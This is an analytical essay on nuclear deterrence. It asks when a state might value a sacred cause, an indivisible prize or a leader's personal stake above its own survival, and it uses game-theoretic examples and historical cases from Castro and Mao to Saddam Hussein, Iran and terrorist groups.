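On 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Fidel Castro that the struggle with capitalism would last until one system had won the whole world, and he was sure it would be communism. But in the same letter he rejected Castro's proposal for a nuclear first strike (Khrushchev and Castro 1962, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*). Communists fought "not in order to die", he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and win more later.

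Mutual assured destruction can hold even between rivals whose goals conflict as sharply as Soviet and American goals did, because each must survive to get what it wants. It cannot deter a state that ranks some goal above its own survival, even if that state is rational.

In the running example, lasting peace is worth 100 points and a first strike on a peaceful rival is worth −50. A first strike is therefore better than lasting peace only if it brings the attacker something worth more than 150 points that peace would not. If the attacker's goal is to destroy the rival, any nuclear war between two states with secure arsenals achieves it, so the value of that goal raises F, W and S by the same amount.

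| Value of the rival's destruction | V | F | W | S | Temptation test | Highest chance of attack at which peace is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −50 | −60 | −65 | passes by 150 | 97% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 35 | passes by 50 | 91% |
| 147 | 100 | 97 | 87 | 82 | passes by 3 | 38% |
| 160 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 95 | fails | none |

A state that values its rival's destruction at 100 points hates that rival a great deal, but it keeps the peace even if it thinks the rival is 90% likely to attack. At 147 points, it would leave a trusted rival alone but attack one it thought about 50% likely to attack. Hatred can therefore make a state willing to attack out of fear before it makes the state want war for its own sake.

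Most goals are less certain than this one. A war for a holy city or a revolution might fail, and peace might bring the same result in time. If g is the value of the goal, s the chance of reaching it through a first strike and t the chance of reaching it in peace, attacking is the better choice only if (s − t)g is greater than 150. If s is 50% and t is 20%, the goal has to be worth more than 500 points. If t is 40%, that rises to 1,500. This may partly explain Khrushchev's patience, since a believer who expects the course of history to bring victory loses little by waiting. Believers have much more reason to gamble when they think the cause is about to be lost for good.

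Harsher retaliation raises the threshold. If a first strike were worth −200 instead of −50, a goal that striking was certain to achieve would have to be worth more than 300 points. But no amount of destruction would deter a state that would accept any loss, however large, for its goal.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

A prize seems most likely to become worth a ruinous war when the rivals cannot share it. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible by nature. States usually disagree about several things at once, so they can trade concessions. They can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as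 Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts.

Fearon notes that, in principle, one candidate could have reigned in Spain for three years and the other for one. Probably nobody suggested this, because it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended it at home. He concludes that when a prize is indivisible, domestic politics is usually the reason, and that nationalism has made land much harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it.

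Jerusalem fits this account. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) repeats a report that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat said at Camp David that a billion Muslims would never forgive him if he did not receive full sovereignty in East Jerusalem. Arafat may have been bargaining, but his objection was about what others would accept. The political scientist Ron Hassner, whose work Powell summarises, thinks disputes over sacred places are harder to settle because people often see these places as inherently indivisible. Hassner also finds that a long dispute can itself make a territory look indivisible.

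Powell's answer was a lottery with the same odds as war. Only the commitment problem rules out such a lottery. He extends this reasoning to leaders who enjoy risk. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler, who accepts a series of bets that he can expect to end in the loss of both his state and his regime. Even this gambler would do better with a lottery that had the same odds as war but none of its destruction.

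The argument works for a province valued for its taxes, but less well for a shrine. A believer may think that drawing lots for a holy place dishonours it but dying for it does not, even if the odds of winning it are the same. An enforceable lottery would not satisfy him, because he cares about how the matter is settled as well as who wins.

An indivisible prize rules out compromise, but nuclear war becomes attractive only if one side also values the prize more than it fears ruin. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war over an indivisible province, and the war would do 160 points of damage to A. Fighting is better than giving up the province only if the province is worth more than 160/0.6, or about 267 points. Below that value, A may bluff and take risks, as in Chicken, but it would rather give up the whole province than fight.

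### What happens when values are sacred

Psychologists and anthropologists have studied people who seem unwilling to trade something they value for any benefit. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. The paper uses the term "moral absolutists" for those who rejected a compromise however great the benefit to their people. This group included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

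The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first considered a painful compromise in exchange for peace, the second considered the same compromise with an added material benefit, and the third considered it with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. The table gives one example for each population.

| Participants | Compromise | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
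|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
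| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

As a bargaining model would predict, the material addition softened opposition among participants who were not absolutists. Absolutists, however, were angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal when the material terms were better. This happened even in versions where the material addition was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of attack. That matters for deterrence, which offers a state much the same thing in return for restraint.

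Symbolic sacrifices worked better. Among absolutist students, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, a Palestinian one cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. These concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out, which counts against treating every dispute over a sacred place as a commitment problem.

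The experiments show that some people do not weigh money or safety against certain values in the usual way, but not that these people would accept their nation's destruction. The deals were hypothetical, the participants were ordinary people rather than leaders, and the researchers asked about anger and violence instead of survival. The experiments also tested offers, whereas deterrence relies mainly on threats.

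There is also some evidence about threats. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes brain scans of supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, as they decided how far they would go for different causes. Part of the brain associated with deliberate control was less active when the cause was sacred. The researchers linked this to earlier findings that material penalties, like rewards, have less influence on decisions about sacred values. But militants' supporters are an extreme sample, a limit that *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* also notes in such studies, and their brain scans cannot show what a cabinet would do.

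Critics of this research call such values "pseudo-sacred", because people in laboratory studies will trade them away for a good enough reason, such as saving many lives. The anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers in the 2007 experiments, replies in *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) that most of those studies asked American students to state their preferences. His own teams have interviewed fighters who were risking their lives, and he points to suicide bombers who sacrificed themselves and even their families.

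Atran is right that students' questionnaire answers are poor evidence about soldiers. But a nuclear war would kill millions of the devoted person's own people, and the students compromised when faced with that kind of cost. Nobody has run a field study that puts this choice to people with the power to make it.

Cavatorta and colleagues found much more room for compromise. In the spring of 2022 they surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis, chosen to represent each population. Each respondent ranked eight possible deals and then placed the existing situation among them. The deals covered eight issues, including settlements, a Palestinian state, the location of the capitals and access to holy sites, which could be combined in 256 ways. On average, both populations preferred 55 of the 256 combinations to the existing situation.

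This result doesn't refute the sacred-values experiments. Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that respondents could trade one issue against another, and their averages can hide a minority who would reject every deal. They also collected their data before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and they found that exposure to violence made Israelis less willing to compromise. The studies suggest that a public may accept a settlement that its most committed members would fight. Someone judging a nuclear rival therefore needs to know how much power those members have, and a national poll may reveal little about that.

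### Leaders who do not pay for the war

A government may also start a ruinous war because the people who decide on it expect others to suffer the consequences. Fearon sets this explanation aside in his article but considers it very important in practice. A leader with no strange beliefs, who values his own life and power above everything, can still choose a war that is terrible for his country.

In the example of the province worth 100 points, A had a 60% chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 10 points, and B would give up at most 70 points to avoid it. If A's leader bears none of that loss, war is worth 60 points to him, and B can still offer him a better deal. But if victory would also bring him prestige worth 20 points, war is worth 0.6 × 120 = 72 to him, which is more than the 70 points B would give up. The war then happens even though A's people and B would both prefer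 a treaty.

Leaders would find it much harder to leave the suffering to others in a nuclear war. If the country loses 150 points by striking first and its leader bears a share k of that loss, he benefits from the strike only if he gains more than 150 × k. In a distant conventional war, k may be close to zero. In a nuclear war, he would probably lose his capital city, his army, his family and the state that gave him power even if he survived in a bunker, so the bunker would lower k much less than it seems to.

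The exceptions are leaders who have little left to lose. One who is dying, or who expects a mob or a rival faction to kill him next week, may bear almost none of the extra loss. He may also care about his place in history or a reward after death. Most such leaders would still need other people to carry out the order. In March 1945, with defeat certain, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and railways. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials and commanders obstructed the order because they expected to go on living in Germany. Nuclear forces designed to respond within minutes leave officials much less time to resist.

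### What Castro proposed in 1962

Castro proposed the first strike that Khrushchev refused, and this is one of the best-documented cases of a leader who seemed ready to sacrifice his country. On the night of 26 October 1962, Castro was convinced that the United States would attack within three days. He went to the Soviet ambassador's home at two in the morning and stayed until seven, dictating draft after draft of a letter. According to Alekseev (1962), *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, Castro put the chance of escaping an attack at only 5%.

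In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, which the Kennedy presidential library reproduces, Castro called an air strike on selected targets more likely than an invasion, and promised only that Cubans would resist such a strike. But if the Americans tried to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". Alekseev asked him outright whether he wanted a Soviet first strike. Castro answered that he did not want to say so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union should wipe them off the face of the earth before they could strike it.

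Khrushchev replied as if Castro had proposed starting a world war, and Castro complained that Khrushchev had misunderstood him. According to *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (Alekseev, 1962), Castro told the ambassador he had meant a strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying there with the Cubans. Alekseev assured him that Moscow had understood the condition, but Moscow still would not use nuclear weapons automatically.

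The letter doesn't show that Castro put the revolution above Cuba's survival. He assumed that an invasion would lead to nuclear war in any case, and a state that is certain of nuclear war may gain by striking first. He spelled out this reasoning in his letter of 31 October, quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, arguing that the aggressor should not be allowed to choose when to use nuclear weapons because whoever struck first would have a considerable advantage. Even a leader who badly wanted to live could follow this logic of preemptive war, in which W is higher than S.

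The same letter contains better evidence for the darker interpretation. Castro wrote that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, but had not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles or to yield. Withdrawal was possible, and it ended the crisis. If Castro was telling the truth, he preferred a high risk of annihilation to giving way. At a 1992 conference in Havana, he said that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. History News Network reports that he told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, that he had expected Cuba's total destruction if Khrushchev took his advice.

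Castro made these statements after the danger had passed, when he was angry with Khrushchev or defending his reputation, so they may exaggerate how calmly he had faced death. He acted more cautiously. On 28 October he agreed that Cuban anti-aircraft batteries would hold their fire during negotiations, though he still rejected American flights over Cuba and any inspection on its soil.

In November, Castro again faced a choice between pride and safety. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, published Soviet records of his talks with the Soviet deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan. About a hundred smaller nuclear weapons were still on the island, unknown to the Americans. The Cubans told Mikoyan that they had been ready to "die beautifully" for the socialist camp. Castro ordered his forces to fire on low-flying American reconnaissance planes, but he accepted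 the removal of Soviet bombers and pleaded to keep the remaining nuclear weapons. He also told Cuba's representative at the United Nations to use them as leverage in negotiations, which suggests that he wanted to survive.

Castro probably accepted far more risk than Khrushchev did, partly out of pride and partly because he thought an attack was coming whatever he did. The record does not establish that he would have chosen Cuba's destruction over a safe peace. He also never controlled the missiles, so he could make his proposal knowing that someone else would have to decide. Mikoyan was unwilling to rely on a reassuring interpretation. When he heard about the instructions to the United Nations representative, he concluded that all the nuclear weapons had to leave, and he told Castro so on 22 November.

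### What Mao said in 1957

Mao Zedong's remarks are even more alarming at first sight. In November 1957, he told communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover within some years. The Soviet Union had launched the first artificial satellite a few weeks earlier, and Mao was arguing that the communist countries were now stronger and should stop fearing the United States.

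He said that enough people would survive to enjoy the victory, not that China should accept extinction for the sake of socialism. In the terms of the example, he was disputing how bad nuclear war would be, which is a belief about F and W. That belief is still dangerous, because the prospect of nuclear war may not deter a state that expects to survive it. But evidence about blast and fallout can change the belief, whereas the same evidence would not move someone who already accepted ruin.

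Mao also had a reason to sound indifferent. China had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had more than once hinted at using its own against China. A government that cannot retaliate can still try to make nuclear threats look useless by claiming not to fear them. Nobody can tell from the speech alone how far Mao believed his claim.

China's later behaviour suggests that it wanted to survive. In August 1958 its artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island just off its coast that Chinese Nationalist forces held. When the American navy escorted supply ships there, Mao ordered his gunners not to fire on American vessels, and in October he suspended the bombardment. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and kept a small arsenal for decades. In 1969, after deadly border clashes with the Soviet Union, its leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack,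 moved senior officials out of Beijing and reopened talks on the border.

Mao was bold when others carried more of the risk. In his telegram on the Cuban crisis, Alekseev complained that Chinese diplomats in Havana were urging Cubans to resist and giving blood in solidarity, while the Soviet Union was trying to avoid a war that would have hit its own cities. Mao also took risks himself, since China had started the Quemoy crisis and risked war with the United States over it. But both then and in 1969, he drew back before the danger became extreme.

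### How often a state would choose ruin

These cases support the objection that states rarely choose extinction. Individuals often die for a cause because they expect their family, nation or faith to outlive them, but a state that destroys itself usually destroys the people for whom the cause exists. Even Atran's examples of devotion mostly fit this pattern. Leonidas and his Spartans died defending Greece at Thermopylae, and Greece survived. Churchill said in 1940 that Britain's story should end only when "each of us lies choking in his own blood", but Atran grants that Britain had some hope of preventing an invasion. The Soviet Union fought on in 1941 because its enemy offered only enslavement or annihilation, so fighting was its best chance of survival.

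Japan in August 1945 came closer to putting something else above survival. After two atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war, the six leaders who directed the war were still evenly divided over the terms of surrender, though all six insisted on preserving the imperial throne. The emperor decided to surrender, even though government propaganda had called on the whole nation to die. But the decision was close, and some officers attempted a coup to prevent the surrender.

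Survivors of this kind are not a random sample, though, and few governments have faced the choice. The reply to the objection is that deterrence needs to fail only once. If nine nuclear states each change leaders every ten years, they will have about 90 leaders in a century. If one leader in a thousand would put a cause above national survival, the chance that at least one of the 90 would is about 9%. If officials would stop nine out of ten such leaders, the chance that at least one would not be stopped is still almost 1%. These rates are guesses, and the true ones could be far lower. But the calculation shows why a good record with a few dozen leaders does not prove that deterrence will hold.

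The arithmetic does not show whether any particular rival values something above survival, since it would cast suspicion on every government, including one's own. A state that treated every hostile rival as suicidal would give those rivals good reason to fear an attack.

States can also bring about their own ruin without preferring it to peace. By the formula for limited attacks, a state that hopes to gain 5 points and would lose 160 in a nuclear war accepts a risk of about 3%. If the prize is worth 50 points because of honour or faith, it accepts a risk of 24%. Atran thinks that the United States, China and Russia run risks over Taiwan and Ukraine mainly for respect and national significance, because nothing there threatens the territory of any of the three. Others would dispute this, especially for Russia and China, whose governments describe both places as matters of security. But if he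 is even partly right, sacred stakes matter more because a state might take a one-in-four chance of destruction for them, believing that the other side will give way, than because it might choose destruction outright.

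## Telling an undeterrable rival from one that has not yet been deterred

A rival is undeterrable if no threat or assurance that its opponent could credibly make would dissuade it from an act, and only undeterred if the threats and assurances made so far have not dissuaded it. Both kinds of rival ignore warnings, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. But a clearer threat or a more believable promise may still stop a rival that is only undeterred.

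### Why a failed threat proves little

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) lists the conditions that must hold before a threat of punishment can work. The adversary must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must influence its decisions. The threat must endanger something the adversary values more than what it expects to gain by acting. The adversary must also believe that the threatener would carry out the threat, but would hold back if the adversary complied.

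If a rival weighs costs and benefits, and each of the other four conditions for deterrence independently holds 80% of the time, then all four hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Even this deterrable rival would ignore about 59% of the threats it received, so one failure is weak evidence that a rival is undeterrable.

In July 1990, eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that her government took no position on disputes between Arab states, such as Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. The United States had not clearly threatened war, so the invasion does not show that a clear threat would have failed. *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran* (Eisenstadt, 2026) finds a similar problem in four decades of American dealings with Tehran. Washington sent mixed messages, drew ill-conceived red lines and tried to reassure voters who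 feared another war, all of which encouraged Iran to test the limits.

Calling a rival undeterrable also means little unless we specify the act that threats would not prevent. Manara Magazine's *The War Against Iran* (2026) argues that threats of "obliteration" will not move Tehran from its nuclear military objectives. That would be a failure of compellence, the use of threats to make a state give something up, and it would not show whether Iran would fire a nuclear weapon if it had one.

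Whether a rival is undeterrable also depends on who is making the threat. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that threats harsh enough to deter terrorists exist, but that American humanity and idealism prevent the United States from making them. On that view, a more brutal government could deter a group that Washington cannot.

Even careful analysts can mistake an adversary that is different for one that is undeterrable. In its summary of a 2009 London conference, *Deterrence in the Twenty-first Century* (Cain, 2010) says that nothing practical will stop some adversaries, but that understanding their culture and aims should reduce the number of such cases. It also warns that holding values unlike the West's does not make an adversary irrational. Yet a few pages later, it contrasts the rational leaders of the Soviet Union with modern adversaries who do not operate "within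 the same rational framework".

### China before and after its first bomb

In January 1963, President Kennedy told the French minister André Malraux that China's leaders would be ready to sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own people. That July, he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month.

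Mao's remarks about surviving a nuclear war had made the fear that China could not be deterred understandable, but a nuclear-armed China backed away from a larger war after its 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, less than a decade after his predecessors had considered bombing China's nuclear sites.

Liberty Unbound's *Iraq* used China's record to argue against invading Iraq, asking why deterrence should fail against Saddam when it had contained Mao and Stalin. The comparison has some merit, but two leaders are a small sample, and Saddam had a worse record of starting wars he could not win.

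### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In *Next Stop Baghdad*, published in 2002, the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack described hawks who wanted to make toppling Saddam "phase two" of the war on terrorism. Pollack came to support an invasion himself. He thought Saddam misjudged his chances so badly that, even though he did not want to die, nobody could rely on threats to restrain him once he had nuclear weapons.

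Mearsheimer and Walt used the same history in *Can Saddam Be Contained?* (2002) to argue that he could be. They called the claim that Saddam was too reckless to deter the "trump card" of those who wanted war in *An unnecessary war* (2003), a version published in Prospect as the war began. When Saddam attacked Iran in 1980, its new government was urging Iraqis to overthrow him and its army was in disarray. When he attacked Kuwait, he had reason to think that the Americans would stay out. Both wars were disastrous mistakes, but no stronger power had clearly told him before either one that it would fight.

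In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a terrible price if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Saddam had used poison gas on Iranians and Kurds, who could not reply in kind, but he did not use it on the American-led coalition or on Israel. He did set fire to the oil wells. He seems to have distinguished between the threats, perhaps because he found a nuclear reply to poison gas easier to believe in than a nuclear reply to burning oil. The evidence is not conclusive, because bombing had also damaged the Iraqi units that would have fired the gas.

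The main question is whether a clear threat can correct a leader who misjudges the odds. It can if the threat reaches him, but Saddam had killed subordinates who displeased him, and few of those left would tell him bad news. This is the strongest part of Pollack's case. Mearsheimer and Walt's best reply is that at least one warning got through to Saddam in 1991.

Other advocates of war had much weaker arguments. Record (2003) quotes the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, as saying that the drive to possess such weapons "brings about the inevitability that they will be used". Record points out that the Bush administration did not apply this logic to North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear programme and a leader who was, if anything, less predictable.

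After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years earlier and had no active nuclear programme. The war therefore never tested whether threats could have restrained a nuclear-armed Saddam. He had let others doubt that he had disarmed, partly to deter Iran, and analysts had misread this behaviour.

### Iran as a "martyr state"

In August 2006, the historian Bernard Lewis argued in *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes* that Iran differed radically from every nuclear power because its rulers had an apocalyptic view of the world. Lewis wrote that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and his followers believed the final struggle between good and evil had already begun, and that retaliation would hardly frighten people who expected to go to heaven. He noted that Ahmadinejad had promised to answer the United States about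 Iran's nuclear programme by 22 August, which that year was the anniversary of the prophet Muhammad's night journey to heaven. Lewis thought an attack on that date was far from certain but worth bearing in mind.

The full article, reposted as *Bernard Lewis on Iran and August 22* (2006), also cites an Iranian schoolbook in which Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, says that Iranians will either all become free or reach the greater freedom of martyrdom. Lewis concluded that for people who think this way, mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement". August 22 passed without an attack, but Israel National News has since used the line to argue that Iran wants a bomb for the apocalypse, not for deterrence.

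Andrew Grotto, a national security analyst, examined the theory that Iran is a "martyr state" in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). According to its abstract, Israel's ambassador in Washington, Michael Oren, had said that some Israeli experts thought Iran's leaders might sacrifice half of all Iranians to destroy Israel. *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (Scoblete, 2013) reports that Grotto expected such a novel claim to have a great deal of evidence behind it. He found a few opinion pieces and a report by an Israeli think tank, which writers kept citing. He added that no government in recorded history had wilfully pursued a policy it knew would directly cause its own destruction.

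Grotto's historical claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because governments that ruin themselves seldom know beforehand that they will. His criticism of the evidence is stronger, since Lewis relied on speeches, schoolbooks and a president who did not control Iran's armed forces. Khomeini's conduct is better evidence. In 1988, after eight years of war with Iraq, he accepted a ceasefire because the costs had become too great, even though he valued martyrdom highly enough to envy the dead. Owen, in *Trump is walking into a holy war*, quotes Khomeini's lament that those who had died as martyrs were happy and that he was unhappy to still be alive.

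Later behaviour fits this pattern. Eisenstadt describes a government that presents itself as seeking martyrdom but has made avoiding another major conventional war an "all-consuming preoccupation". It works through allied militias, spreads its attacks across several countries and often pauses after a direct strike. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the country's partners have included a secular, Arab nationalist government in Syria, which a purely religious strategy would have ruled out.

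This evidence concerns the leaders who ruled until February 2026. In a study published that month, Eisenstadt warned that leaders more willing to take risks might use force with fewer limits, or lash out if they thought the regime was about to fall. The war that followed brought more hardline leaders to power, so decades of caution under Khamenei are weaker evidence of how Iran would act now.

### Terrorist groups

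The American *National Security Strategy* of 2002, which Trager and Zagorcheva quote, declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Its supporters gave three reasons: terrorists are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no "return address" for retaliation.

Trager and Zagorcheva answer that terrorist groups usually have ranked goals and choose tactics that serve them. A bomber who is willing to die also needs people who are not, such as financiers with bank accounts. A large attack also takes years to prepare, and Mohamed Atta began planning the attacks of September 2001 in Hamburg in 1996. Suppose a plotter values a successful attack at 100 points. At the start, when the chance of success is 5%, an expected punishment worth more than 5 points would stop him, but on the final morning, when the chance is 80%, it would have to be worth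 more than 80.

Even highly motivated groups may fear for their cause. Trager and Zagorcheva compare two Muslim armed groups in the southern Philippines. One, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, wanted self-rule for its region and had let al-Qaeda recruits train in its camps. It kept fighting after Philippine troops overran its main base in 2000. After September 2001, the United States threatened to list it as a terrorist organisation and to withhold $30 million of aid from its area, while the Philippine government offered to negotiate. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its Southeast Asian ally, Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the army intelligence.

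The American and Philippine governments used force against the smaller Abu Sayyaf. A 2002 operation with about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred fighters. Most of the leaders survived, the group moved to another island, and two of the three hostages died.

The groups differ too much to compare cleanly, since Abu Sayyaf lived mainly on ransoms and had few political demands to meet. But the Front's history is good evidence. It had worked with al-Qaeda before, so it was not simply uninterested in doing so, and it changed course after it faced different threats and offers. It signed a peace agreement in 2014 and later led the region's government.

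Trager and Zagorcheva also discuss Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A 1996 Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 people from their homes but did not stop Hezbollah's attacks on Israeli forces in Lebanon. An American-brokered agreement then barred Hezbollah from attacking targets inside Israel and Israel from attacking Lebanese civilians, and it largely held for years. In July 2006, after the article appeared, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid and set off a month of war. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had misjudged a threat that would otherwise have deterred him. He said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known what would follow.

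Trager and Zagorcheva classify only parts of al-Qaeda as undeterrable, meaning that they will run any risk and want nothing their enemy could concede. Even for these parts, the record doesn't make clear whether they were undeterrable or had not yet been deterred. From 1983 to 1998 the United States suffered about 2,400 terrorist incidents and retaliated with military force three times. Osama bin Laden may have concluded from this record and the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia that the United States would not make the sacrifices a serious response required.

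### Why a deterrable state may pretend to be mad

A rival that seems not to care about its own survival can make threats that nobody would believe from a calmer rival. Richard Nixon reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman in 1968 that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, and called this his "madman theory". In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to make concessions. Nobody has traced any North Vietnamese concession to the alert.

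*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models a dispute between two countries that can end in a settlement, a limited war or a total war. If each leader knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows it, the only outcome is peace. But if each thinks the other might be a "crazy type", who is aggressive whether or not it serves their interests, a rational leader may gain by acting crazy, and two rational leaders can end up in a limited war.

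A simpler game shows why a sane leader can gain by pretending to be crazy. Suppose A demands an island worth 5 points to B. B thinks there is a 1% chance that A's leader is crazy and would respond to resistance by starting a war that leaves B 160 points worse off than giving in. A sane leader would back down if B resisted.

1. B does better to give in if it puts the chance of a crazy leader above 5/165, or about 3%.
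2. If only crazy leaders made wild threats, B would give in to every wild threat, so sane leaders would start making them.
3. If all sane leaders made them, a threat would tell B nothing. Its estimate would stay at 1%, and it would resist.
4. In equilibrium, about a third of sane leaders make wild threats. This raises B's estimate to exactly 3%, and B sometimes gives in and sometimes resists.

If the initial chance that a leader is crazy were 5%, B would give in even if every sane leader pretended to be crazy. A few crazy leaders can therefore make pretending worthwhile for sane ones.

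Pretending also carries a risk that the game leaves out, because a rival that believes the act may attack first. The commentator Victor Davis Hanson had written that a leader could get around deterrence by feigning insanity or a wish for the apocalypse. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* replies that the only people convinced of Iran's wish for the apocalypse seem to be those calling for an attack on Iran. The political scientist Roseanne McManus has since found that a reputation for madness generally weakens a leader's ability to deter challenges, though it may help in some crises. Acharya and Grillo likewise find that the strategy benefits a leader only under certain conditions.

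### How much an extreme threat reveals

Suppose that 5% of hostile rivals are undeterrable, that 90% of these make extreme threats, and that 60% of the others do too, because they are bluffing, angry or speaking to supporters at home. Of 1,000 such rivals, 50 are undeterrable and 45 of them make extreme threats, as do 570 of the other 950. If a rival makes an extreme threat, the chance that it is undeterrable is 45/615, or about 7%.

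Repeating the threat adds little evidence, because a leader who gains by making one threat will make more. Actions that a bluffer would be reluctant to take are more informative. The percentages in the table are all invented, and each row starts again from 5%.

| What the rival does | Share of undeterrable rivals that would do it | Share of other rivals that would do it | New estimate that it is undeterrable |
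|---|---|---|---|
| Makes extreme threats | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Attacks after a vague warning | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| Rejects a safe way out that it believes in | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Backs down when costs rise | 10% | 60% | 1% |

The starting estimate of how common undeterrable rivals are matters as much as the evidence about a particular rival. If 1% of rivals are undeterrable, an extreme threat raises the probability that the rival making it is undeterrable to 1.5%. If 20% are, the same threat raises it to 27%. Two analysts who read the same speech can therefore disagree widely without either making a mistake in logic, so they should discuss their starting estimates first.

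### Questions for judging a particular rival

The analyst should first name the act at issue, such as a nuclear attack, the seizure of a province or a refusal to disarm, and then answer the questions separately for each act.

| Question | Evidence that the rival is only undeterred | Evidence that it may be undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| Did it understand the threat? | Its officials get the terms wrong, or the threatener contradicted itself | Its private messages state the terms correctly |
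| Did it believe the threat? | It made no preparations for retaliation | It hid its leaders and moved civilians out of cities before attacking |
| Did it expect holding back to keep it safe? | The threatener had attacked it, or raised its demands, after it complied | It privately trusted a guarantee and still refused it |
| Do costs change its behaviour? | It retreats or chooses smaller attacks as costs rise | It stays on course as costs rise and its chances fall |
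| What does it protect? | It shelters its leaders, money and allies | It gives these up although it had a safe alternative |
| Who decides? | People with a lot to lose | People who expect to die soon, or who have passed up safety before |

A rival deserves the label "undeterrable" only if it meets most of the criteria in the right-hand column. Private messages and beliefs are the hardest evidence to get, so a careful analyst will often have to answer "unknown". The analyst also has to repeat the assessment when the leaders change.

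A rival's restraint is also hard to interpret. Lowther (2013) observes in *Thinking about Deterrence* that successful deterrence is hard to demonstrate, since a quiet rival may never have wanted to attack. Trager and Zagorcheva warn of "temporary deterrence", in which a group holds back only while it prepares a larger strike. Before 7 October 2023, Israeli officials believed they had deterred Hamas while it was preparing the attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

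Eisenstadt recommends judging deterrence by degree, asking whether a rival acts less often, with weaker means and against less important targets. This method works for militias and missile attacks, which happen often enough to count. It is much less useful for nuclear attacks, because there should be no series of them to measure.

### The cost of being wrong in either direction

A government may start an unnecessary war if it wrongly calls a rival undeterrable, or suffer an attack it could have prevented or prepared for if it wrongly calls the rival deterrable. Suppose the rival has no nuclear weapons yet. Lasting peace with a deterrable rival is worth 100 points, and a preventive attack is worth 80 against either kind of rival. An undeterrable rival, left alone, will arm and strike first, which is worth −65. Attacking is therefore 20 points worse than waiting if the rival is deterrable and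 145 points better if it is not, so attacking has the higher expected value once the chance that the rival is undeterrable exceeds 20/165, or about 12%.

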